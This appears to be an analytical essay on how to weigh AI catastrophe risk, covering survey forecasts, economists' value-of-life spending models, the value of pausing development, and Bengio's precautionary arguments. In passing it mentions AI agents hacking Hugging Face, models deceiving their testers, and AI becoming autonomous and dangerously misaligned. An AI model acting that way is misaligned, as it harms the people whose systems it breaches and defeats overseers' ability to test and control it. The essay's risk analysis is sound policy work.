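Comparing forecasts of risk with and without safeguards can understate their benefit, because governments are more likely to adopt them when AI is dangerous. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI is equally likely to be dangerous or mild. Without safeguards, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if AI is dangerous and 1 per cent if it is mild. Safeguards remove nine tenths of the risk in both cases. Governments adopt them nine times out of ten if AI is dangerous, but only one time in ten if it is mild. A forecaster who knows this would put the risk at 1.8 per cent if governments adopt safeguards and 2.9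 per cent if they don't. That gap of about 1 point is much smaller than the effect of the safeguards, since imposing them in every case rather than in none would cut the average risk from 10.5 per cent to 1.05 per cent.

The answers in the table were also shaky because they changed a great deal when participants spent longer on a similar question. In a ten-minute forecast, the median sceptic gave a 15 per cent chance that the United States would adopt at least four of the 12 policies. When participants later spent about an hour on a version that required at least five, the sceptics' median was 50 per cent. Adopting at least five cannot be more likely than adopting at least four, so the extra thought or the new wording must have changed their minds. The concerned group's median fell from 65 to 36 per cent.

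A better question would tell forecasters which policy to assume. Kestin and Soares did this in their Harvard survey by specifying that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The answer estimates the risk if governments stay out, so it is close to the p that a government considering new rules needs for the break-even rule. Respondents could still factor in any safety work the companies chose to do.

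Before the talk, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a nearly identical question without the clause. The clause probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because few AI researchers can have been confident enough in 2023 that governments would step in. Someone who put the risk at 50 per cent if nobody intervenes and 5 per cent overall would have to be at least 90 per cent sure of an intervention, even if it removed the risk entirely. The averages, about 50 and 16 per cent, require less confidence but still imply that intervention removes roughly two thirds of the risk.

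The audience is a likelier explanation for much of the gap. They had come to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only about half of them completed both surveys. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed with the Statement on AI Risk, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey with the same wording. That question had no clause about unimpeded companies, so the clause cannot have caused this difference.

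The scale may also have contributed. The researchers had typed in a number, whereas the Harvard audience chose from seven ranges. The middle one, "roughly a coin flip", is a natural choice for someone with no firm view. AI also progressed rapidly in the more than two years between the surveys. Kestin and Soares list all these differences and do not claim that the clause was responsible.

Showing the clause to a random half of one audience and comparing their estimates with the other half's would measure how much protection people expect from governments. A large difference would help explain why so many people with low credences want strong rules. They may have given low numbers because they expected governments to adopt those rules.

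## What economists calculate a small risk is worth

Forecasters can estimate the p in the break-even rule, but the rule also requires putting a dollar value on the loss. When American agencies decide whether a safer road or cleaner air is worth the cost, they value each death prevented at about $10 million. Economists have applied the same figure to extinction by AI. Their calculations support spending a good deal of money to reduce a 1 per cent risk, but give much weaker support to halting AI development at that level of risk.

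### A 1 per cent risk at $10 million a life

The $10 million is the *value of a statistical life*, the amount governments use as the value of preventing one expected death. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay to avoid a small risk, or by looking at what people already do, such as how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying for an extra $1,000, together they receive $10 million for one expected death.

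The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the figure to AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reasons as follows:

1. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000 a person.
2. American GDP is about $85,000 a person, so this is more than the country produces in a year.
3. If the danger lies within the next two decades, people can spread the payment over 20 years. That makes $5,000 a year, or 5.9 per cent of GDP, which Jones rounds to 5.

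This is the most people should pay to remove the *whole* risk. A precaution that removes a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth as much. The last column of this table multiplies that smaller sum by 330 million Americans.

| Risk of extinction | Value per person of removing all of it | Value per person of removing a tenth | Value to the US of removing a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500,000 | $50,000 | $16.5 trillion |
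| 1% | $100,000 | $10,000 | $3.3 trillion |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $1,000 | $330 billion |
| 1 in 30 million | 33 cents | 3 cents | $11 million |

Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion. Over 20 years that comes to $6.2 trillion. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent should support the programme if it would remove about 4 per cent of that risk. At 1 per cent, it would have to remove about 19 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, the programme would cost more than it is worth even if it removed the whole risk, because doing so is worth only $3.3 trillion.

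The bottom row uses 1 in 30 million, the public's median answer when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds instead of a percentage. At those odds, removing the entire risk is worth $110 million to the whole country. Even the National Science Foundation's $20 million in grants for AI safety research would be worth the money only if it removed nearly a fifth of the risk. Someone who really believes the odds are that low has no extinction-based reason to want strong precautions.

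The table assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk, which is doubtful for the largest risks. A worker who wants $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk would not necessarily pay $500,000 to avoid a 5 per cent risk, because most people could not raise that much money.

Human extinction may well also be worse than the same number of separate deaths. Growiec and Prettner (2026) give an evolutionary reason in *The Economics of p(doom)*. A species can survive many deadly gambles by individuals, who may leave children behind, but it cannot survive a gamble that kills everyone. People may therefore accept a risk to their own lives that they would not accept for humanity. If so, the table's figures are too low for anyone who cares about the end of humanity as well as their own death.

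### How much risk the money removes

The $100,000 figure leaves out whether anything useful is for sale. Jones built a model to include this. People choose what share of GDP to spend each year until the danger arrives, which is ten years away in his baseline. If they spend the equivalent of G years of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^G].

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable share that spending a year's GDP would remove. Jones sets δ₀ at 1 per cent and both φ and ξ at a half. He also assumes that each extra dollar of consumption matters less as people get richer, and gives no weight to future generations.

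With these inputs, the best annual spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP. It falls to 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, and to 5.9 per cent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk.

Because nobody knows the true inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, including initial risks from zero to 2 per cent. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in 33.1 per cent of the simulations, because the risk was too small or the spending did too little to reduce it, and at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent. Spending more than zero but less than 1 per cent was best in fewer than one simulation in 50.

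Jones compares these sums with the cost of Covid-19. The disease killed roughly 0.3 per cent of Americans, and the country lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.3 per cent risk of death is worth $30,000 a person, about nine times what Americans gave up. This shows that a rich country will accept a large loss to avoid deaths. But people stayed at home because they could see others dying and might catch the disease that week. They have no such prompt to act on a 1 per cent chance of a disaster in ten years. Jones also doubts that 4 per cent was the right amount.

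The model's baseline answer also fails a simple check. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. The spending lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. Someone who would pay $100,000 to remove the whole risk should not pay $134,000 to remove a third of it.

The cause seems to be a mix-up of time units in the paper's March 2025 version. Jones values a life in years of consumption, about 120 by the time the danger arrives. But he counts ten years of forgone consumption as if it were only one year's, which makes the cost look ten times too small. If we correct only this, spending isn't worthwhile until the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, the AI researchers' median, the best amount to spend is 8.3 per cent of GDP. The best amount would be zero in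 most of the 10 million simulations.

In January 2026, Gilson was still reporting the average of just over 8 per cent. I would not rely on that figure, or on the claim that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is usually justified when the risk is 1 per cent.

The $100,000 figure doesn't depend on the mistake. The corrected result also rests on the pessimistic assumption that spending a year of American GDP would remove only a quarter of the risk. The first few billion dollars could easily remove more risk per dollar, because people have spent so little on the problem. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and that about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022. The field has grown since, but 1 per cent of GDP would be about 6,000 times the 2020 figure, and nobody knows what spending on that scale would achieve.

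### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley's calculation is more modest and more convincing. They ask whether the American government should spend more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" lists measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and assumes they would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth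 $1.27 trillion.

The benefit might come only at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans already alive. That alone covers the cost of the measures, without counting the benefits to foreigners and future generations or any smaller disasters the measures prevent.

The assumed cut of 0.1 percentage points is the least supported part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it as conservative and think 0.5 points more likely, but they don't derive either number. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 points. The two calculations use a similar value of life, but their estimates of how much the same spending reduces the risk differ by a factor of more than 20.

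Most of the $400 billion would also go to stopping pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety research and governance. On their assumptions, that $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe over a decade by about 1 in 65,000. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave a median 1 per cent chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, which is about 0.13 per cent a decade if spread evenly. The $10 billion would be worth spending if it removed a little over 1 per cent of that risk.

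So a person with a very low credence in AI catastrophe can support a large research programme for the same reasons they would support a new crash barrier, without holding any unusual moral views.

Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to the one from future generations, partly because that one would justify almost any sacrifice. It might lead governments to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents would rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject such a policy and would be entitled to do so.

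They put very cautious regulation of new technology in the same group, because it could deprive people alive today of cures and other benefits. Their argument for spending therefore doesn't justify a halt.

### Whether to build it at all

Jones had looked at that choice in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which became a journal article in 2024. Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone.

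Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. A 1 per cent chance of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent that AI adds. People should use the AI at first. As they get richer, they value life more relative to further consumption, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption to them.

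When they reach that point depends on their *risk aversion*, which in this model measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. With a risk aversion of 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a 33 per cent total risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. With a risk aversion of 3, they should stop when the total risk reaches 2 per cent.

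The answer is just as sensitive to the size of the risk. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, it costs 12 per cent of consumption from the start, and nobody should use the AI at all.

In Jones's second model, people either take a single gamble on AI at the start or give up AI for good. The model also allows for medical progress. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that people should accept.

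| Risk aversion | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 (log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or more, consumption can raise well-being only up to a ceiling, so even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only to 7.1 per cent at a risk aversion of 2, and 2.6 per cent at 3. Longer lives have no such ceiling in the model, because they are the same kind of good that extinction would take away. Someone who expects to live 200 years instead of 100 if all goes well can rationally accept a much larger chance of dying now.

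Giving more weight to future generations doesn't always favour caution either. If AI halves the death rate, all future people benefit too, and Jones finds that with very little discounting of the future, an extinction risk above 90 per cent can be acceptable. That result is hard to believe, which is a reason to distrust the model at such extremes. Jones cautioned in a Stanford GSB (2024) article that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

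A person with a credence of 1 per cent should go ahead in all six cases in the table. At 5 per cent, they should give up AI only if they are fairly risk averse and expect no great medical benefits.

Growiec and Prettner reach a far stricter conclusion. They assume a risk aversion of 1.5, a 3 per cent discount rate and an AI that raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year. On these assumptions, a government acting in everyone's interest should develop the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 per cent. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028 per cent, but the results table and the discussion both support 0.28.) The tournament's superforecasters, whose median estimate was 0.38 per cent, would have had to oppose developing it by this standard.

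Most of the gap between this and Jones's thresholds comes from how the models value life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against the minimum needed for survival, and their published results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's value in their baseline raises the threshold from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. People's behaviour towards everyday risks supports a figure much closer to six than to 430, so 0.28 per cent is a weak basis for opposing AI.

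They also calculate what people should pay if development goes ahead anyway. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 per cent chance of extinction 50 years later. Even with log utility, which makes people more willing to take risks than the baseline does, they should give up at least 10 per cent of their consumption every year, forever, to remove both risks. With the growth and discount rates above, the figure is 25 per cent.

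In a world where consumption grows by 30 per cent a year, people who give up a quarter of it still live about as well as they did a year earlier, so the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds. The result is weak evidence about whether people today, whose incomes grow by a couple of per cent a year, should accept a similar cut.

### The value of waiting

Jones mostly compares building dangerous AI with never building it, as do Growiec and Prettner. Many supporters of a pause want a middle option, waiting until people know more.

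Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a natural area that someone could develop now or later, when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if left alone. They showed that preserving the area has an extra value if people expect to learn more, because they can still develop it later but cannot undo development. Economists call this extra value *quasi-option value*. The OECD gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn.

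AI that might cause extinction meets the first two conditions. Here is an invented example of what the third can add. Suppose that advanced AI brings a gain of 100 units if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous. A delay of a few years costs a tenth of the gain, but shows for certain which kind of AI people would be building. For someone whose credence in danger is 5 per cent, the choices are worth:

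- Build now: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45
- Wait, then build only if it is safe: 0.95 × 90 = 85.5
- Never build: 0

This person should reject a permanent ban but strongly support a delay. A ban is better than building now only if their credence in catastrophe is above 9 per cent, while a delay is better at any credence above about 1 per cent. Anyone whose credence is between those figures can consistently expect AI to turn out well, want it built and still campaign for a pause.

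The whole benefit of waiting comes from what people learn in the meantime. If they learn nothing, waiting is worth 35.5 units, less than the 45 from building now. If waiting reveals a dangerous AI only one time in five, the credence needed to justify it rises from 1 per cent to almost 5. A campaigner for a pause therefore has to say what people would learn during it and how.

Some economists have started to model this for AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) covers the period between AI that can automate programming and AI that outperforms the best human experts. In its main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if the leading developer goes at full speed. Pausing for 12 months at the start of the period, and moving the computing power for capability research to safety research, lowers the chance to 15 per cent.

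Starting the pause later does not give a better result. Safety knowledge gained early protects people through every later stage, whereas a late pause comes after they have faced much of the risk. Delaying the pause makes sense only if stronger models would make safety research much more productive and early findings would soon be out of date.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a milder precaution than a pause. The developer moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service over 18 months. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if it starts lower.

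The same proportional effect would cut a risk of 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $50,000 a person, which is a lot to gain in exchange for two months of AI services. But the effect follows from assumptions about how quickly safety research produces useful knowledge, and Gan says the figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk.

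Waiting can also stop people from learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, which is slow, from learning by developing the technology, which is risky because development is irreversible. It argues that the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have done no significant harm and have taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

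Its proposed remedy is a speed limit on development that regulators adjust as evidence comes in. A person with a low credence has good reason to like this, since development stays fast while the evidence is reassuring. Development would slow after the kind of demonstration that the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said would worry them.

### What a delay costs

A pause looks much more harmful if AI would save lives than if it would only bring better software. In Jones's more hopeful case, AI cuts the annual death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A year's delay would then lead to the deaths of an extra 0.5 per cent of the population, which equals the expected deaths from a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction. At $10 million a life, the delay costs $50,000 per person in the population.

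On those assumptions, a one-year halt is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. For someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent, the halt must remove more than a tenth of it. At 1 per cent, it must remove more than half, which is a lot to achieve in a year. At 0.1 per cent, even eliminating the risk would not justify the halt.

These figures probably overstate the cost of delay. AI won't halve the death rate as soon as a company releases it, because new drugs need trials and hospitals change slowly. Many of the people it saved would also be old, with fewer years to gain than the average victim of an extinction. If medical progress would cut the death rate by only a twentieth, the cost of a year's delay falls to $5,000 a person, and a halt that halved a 1 per cent risk would be well worth it. People with the same low credence in catastrophe can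 therefore disagree about a halt because they expect different amounts of medical progress from AI.

Competition between AI companies is a separate problem. Jones described the AI race to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would prefer that everyone slow down but sees no point in doing so alone. A company might even believe it is more careful than its competitors and makes the world safer by staying ahead.

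*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* avoids this difficulty by assuming that the developer starts with a lead of exactly 12 months, which is as long as the pause. A developer with a one-month lead can pause for only one month before a less careful competitor may overtake it.

If a rival carries on during a halt, the halt removes a smaller share of the risk (r in the break-even rule), but most of its cost remains. In the first section's invented example, the halt removes nine tenths of the risk and the threshold is about 11 per cent. If rivals' work reduced that share to a third, the threshold would rise to 30 per cent.

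This problem affects safety research much less. A competitor who refuses to slow down can still copy a published method for making models safer, and has a commercial reason to do so if the method also makes them more reliable. Jones suggests taxing specialised AI chips to fund safety research. The tax would slow development a little in the countries that adopted it, but the research could reduce the risk everywhere.

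## Yoshua Bengio's case for precaution without a known probability

The break-even rule and the economists' models both require a probability of catastrophe. After eight weeks of argument, the two sides of the adversarial collaboration still disagreed about that probability by a factor of more than 100. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal who helped invent modern deep learning, thinks people can choose precautions without settling it. His own credence in catastrophe has been fairly high, but he argues that someone with a credence of 1 per cent should want precautions too.

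### From 20 per cent to "not acceptable"

In 2023, Bengio did give a figure, saying there was a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic" (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). He started from a 50 per cent chance that AI would match human abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale.

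Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from June 2023, has a more careful version of this method. He asks readers for four probabilities, on the assumption that regulation does not change in any relevant way:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if A is true, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
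- C: if A is true, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A and then B or C happen, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

If B and C are independent, the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them happens. Here are two invented sets of answers.

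| | A | B | C | D | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful person | 10% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Worried person | 50% | 20% | 20% | 45% | 9.9% |

None of these answers is outlandish, but the two people end up a hundredfold apart because their disagreements multiply.

Although they disagree about p in the break-even rule, they can still agree about r, the effect of a precaution. Bengio notes that restricting access to such systems by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. For the worried person, the chance of B or C would fall from 36 per cent to about 0.045 per cent, if the people who kept access were no more reckless than everyone else. For both people, the restriction removes more than 99.8 per cent of the risk.

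In later interviews Bengio said what level of risk would be unacceptable instead of estimating the risk. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, he told the Wall Street Journal that autumn that even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe was "not acceptable" because the harm would be so great. He meant both extinction and "less radical" catastrophes, such as the destruction of democracies. He used almost the same words in an April 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and added that nobody, including him, had any guarantee that the AI companies' current approach to safety would fail.

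The 1 per cent figure is not Bengio's estimate of the risk. In the 2023 FAQ he had already recommended "agnostic prudence" in the face of uncertainty, and the figure did not replace that approach.

Bengio became more hopeful between the two interviews. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his research pointed to a technical solution. He proposes training an AI to estimate how likely statements are to be true, whereas today's models learn to imitate and please people. LawZero, the non-profit he founded, is trying to build it.

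Bengio's demands did not soften as his optimism rose, but this need not be probability neglect. If the threshold for precaution is 1 per cent, a risk that falls from 20 per cent to 5 is still above it. The solution also helps only if somebody pays for it. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April, and a full-scale model would cost billions. Bengio also said in the same interview that a small group using AI to seize lasting power was now probably a more likely catastrophe than losing control of AI, partly because he could see a way to prevent the loss of control.

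### What "not acceptable" commits him to

Bengio has not published the argument in formal steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, and nobody can show that the chance is below 1 per cent.
2. A 1 per cent chance of such a catastrophe is unacceptable.
3. Some measures would lower the chance without causing anything comparably bad.
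4. If a risk is unacceptable, people should take such measures.

Therefore governments and companies should take them now, whatever the best estimate of the risk.

Most readers will accept that nobody can show the chance is below 1 per cent. The argument depends mostly on the word "unacceptable", which has a strong and a weak meaning.

In the strong sense, no benefit could make up for a 1 per cent risk of extinction. That view would support a halt, but few people could live by it consistently. In Jones's model of a single gamble on AI, people should accept a risk of more than 1 per cent in all six cases. Someone who rejects that model still has to explain why the risk is below 1 per cent in a world without advanced AI, which would still have nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

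In the weak sense, a 1 per cent risk is worth a lot of effort to reduce. Almost everyone can agree to that, but it doesn't specify how much effort, so the case for an expensive measure depends on the third premise.

Bengio's proposals mostly fit the weak sense. He told 80,000 Hours that because the stakes were so high, researchers should try several technical approaches at once. In the FAQ, he wants to reduce the risks on every front, but only "after evaluating the pros and cons of any preventative measure". He also supports more demanding measures, having signed the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a prohibition.

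Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue from a similar premise for a far more drastic policy. They call a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent measures against events that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They propose a treaty, which could last for decades, that would ban using more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train a model. That limit is about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed.

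The comparison supports strict rules well but a ban less well, since most countries with nuclear power let the reactors run. Scher and colleagues accept that a ban is not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, but argue that superintelligence is an exception because nobody knows how to make it safe. That is a claim about which measures would work, so someone who shares their view of a 10 per cent risk can still reject it.

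### Maximin and the worst plausible probability

Philosophers and economists have proposed rules for choosing when probabilities are missing or unreliable. The simplest is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, but it is absurd as a general rule. It would rule out crossing a road, for example, because the worst outcome is death.

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, argued in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that maximin is reasonable in a limited set of cases. He took three conditions from John Rawls:

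- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.

Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that people don't base the choice on an invented horror story. Crossing a road fails the test because people know roughly how dangerous it is and have good reasons to cross.

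Strict maximin gives no reason to prefer a careful AI policy to a reckless one. Extinction remains possible under any law, because a rival may break the law or a nuclear war may start, so every policy has the same worst outcome.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that avoids this problem by bringing probabilities back. A person who cannot settle on one probability keeps the whole set of plausible ones, calculates how well each option does on average under each of them, and judges the option by its lowest score:

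V(a) = the minimum, over every plausible p, of the expected value of a.

A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg shows why the rule appeals to people. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think black is less likely than red. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if they think black is more likely than red. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Judging each bet by its worst plausible odds explains both, because the urn might contain no black balls or no yellow ones. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds *ambiguity aversion*.

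Suppose someone's best guess at the risk from AI is 1 per cent, but they find anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent plausible. A catastrophe again costs 10,000 units. A hypothetical precaution costs 300 units and halves the risk, so it breaks even if the risk is 6 per cent.

| Credence in catastrophe | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it, including its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 305 |
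| 1% (best guess) | 100 | 350 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 |

The best-guess probability makes the precaution a waste, because it raises the expected loss from 100 to 350. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule still favors the precaution, because its worst expected loss is 800, compared with 1,000 for doing nothing.

This rule goes further than the decision hedge, in which a person averages the probabilities they find credible. If every figure from 0.1 to 10 per cent were equally credible, the average would be about 5 per cent, still too low to justify the precaution. But the rule does not support every precaution. The halt from the first section costs 1,000 units and removes nine tenths of the risk, which brings its worst-case total to 1,100 units, worse than doing nothing.

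Critics object that the decision depends too much on the top of the range. If the person decided that 12 per cent was plausible, they would have to support the halt, even though nothing else in their view had changed. Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise that also gives some weight to the most favourable probability. In this example, the compromise favours the precaution only if the worst case gets at least 60 per cent of the weight. How much weight the worst case deserves is partly a matter of temperament, so two people could share the same range of credences and disagree about the precaution without either making a mistake.

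### Whether AI meets Gardiner's conditions

AI easily meets the condition that probabilities be unreliable. One change of method moved the public's median estimate from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million. Bengio has also revised his own forecasts. Before ChatGPT, he expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years, but by June 2023 he expected it in 5 to 20 years.

It also meets the condition that the worst outcome is unacceptable, at least as far as extinction goes.

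The doubtful condition in Gardiner's test is that people care little about what they would give up. If AI halved the death rate, a person with an incurable disease would care about that more than anything else. Bengio himself writes that more powerful AI "can be immensely useful". A permanent ban on advanced AI therefore fails the test unless one thinks the benefits are small or available by other means.

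Narrower precautions are easier to justify. Bengio would restrict only superhuman systems that nobody has shown to be safe. He considers specialised systems inherently much safer, and wants faster development of AI that serves the public good. If specialised systems could deliver most of the medical progress, little would be lost by waiting for the rest. How much they can deliver is an empirical question, and people who expect major cures to come only from the most general systems will think the same restriction would sacrifice a great deal.

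The cautious option must also guarantee a minimum outcome. A halt can't do that if rivals ignore it. Safety research doesn't guarantee survival either, but people give up almost nothing to fund it.

### Precautions with dangers of their own

Sunstein's best-known objection to precautionary thinking, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that it forbids every option. Banning a pesticide may bring back malaria, and closing nuclear power stations may increase coal burning. Anyone who refuses to impose a serious risk must therefore refuse the precaution as well as the technology. People overlook this, he argues, because they notice some dangers and not others.

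Something similar happens under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Suppose the precaution in the table might itself cause an equally bad catastrophe, perhaps by handing the lead in AI to a reckless government, and that the plausible chance of this is between zero and 3 per cent. The precaution's worst score then rises from 800 to 1,100, and doing nothing becomes the cautious choice. Any upper figure above 2 per cent would have the same effect.

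Bengio considers one such danger in the FAQ, where an imaginary critic warns that fear of extinction could lead to a "Big Brother society" in which the government uses AI to watch everyone and stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Bengio replies that authoritarian governments care first about their own power and lack the checks that prevent disastrous decisions, so protecting democracy also lowers the risk of extinction. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would create some authoritarian risk, but they think the current path creates more.

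Restricting access is a harder case for Bengio. It would greatly reduce the danger from reckless or malicious users, but it would leave the most powerful systems with a few people, and he now thinks a seizure of power is probably the more likely catastrophe. To spread control, he proposed in the FAQ that neutral international organisations develop these systems, and he now hopes for a coalition of countries that would promise not to use AI to dominate others. Restricting access would reduce both risks if such a coalition formed and kept its promise, but without the coalition it would make a seizure of power more likely.

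Sunstein's objection refutes the simple advice to avoid all serious risks. It doesn't show that taking precautions is as risky as not taking them, and Sunstein accepts special caution against catastrophes as long as people also weigh the drawbacks and dangers of caution. A study of how models deceive their testers is unlikely to lead to a dictatorship, while a worldwide system for tracking computer chips might help one. The objection is therefore strongest against the measures that need the most enforcement.

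### The case of the particle colliders

If a 1 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable because the loss is so large, it is hard to say why a one-in-a-million chance is tolerable. If the loss is big enough, any story about the end of the world could justify any expense.

Gardiner would exclude the unrealistic stories, and Bengio distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain". When a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, he says, people should investigate the details instead of dismissing the scenario. Neither draws an exact line, but people did draw one for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator under the Swiss-French border.

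Some opponents of the Large Hadron Collider feared that its collisions would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, and sued to stop it. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, reports that no lawsuit had led to a ruling on whether the danger was real. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed one in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, is immune from legal process in its host countries.

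Johnson argues that a judge who reached the question would have struggled to decide it. Courts asked for an emergency order normally weigh the harm to each side, and that method "begins to unravel" when one of the harms is the end of the planet. Every expert witness would also have had a personal stake in the result, either a career in physics or a fear of being killed.

CERN did take the precaution of having physicists review the danger. They pointed out that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and other astronomical bodies for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider can produce, and that those bodies are still there.

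Even so, a small probability of catastrophe can look less reassuring when multiplied by the number of people alive. Physicists had earlier used astronomical evidence to show that the chance of disaster at a collider on Long Island was below 1 in 50 million. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that this allowed for as many as 120 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, that is $1.2 billion, more than CERN's operating budget for 2008. The figure is an upper bound, and most physicists had theoretical reasons to think the true risk was zero. But a person who judges by the worst plausible probability has to use the upper bound unless they trust the theory.

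A 1 per cent chance of human extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, nearly 700,000 times Kent's figure. The evidence also differs, because collisions like the collider's had already happened many times in nature, but nobody has observed a superhuman AI that turned out to be harmless. The physicists who built the collider almost all agreed that it was safe, whereas half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 per cent or more.

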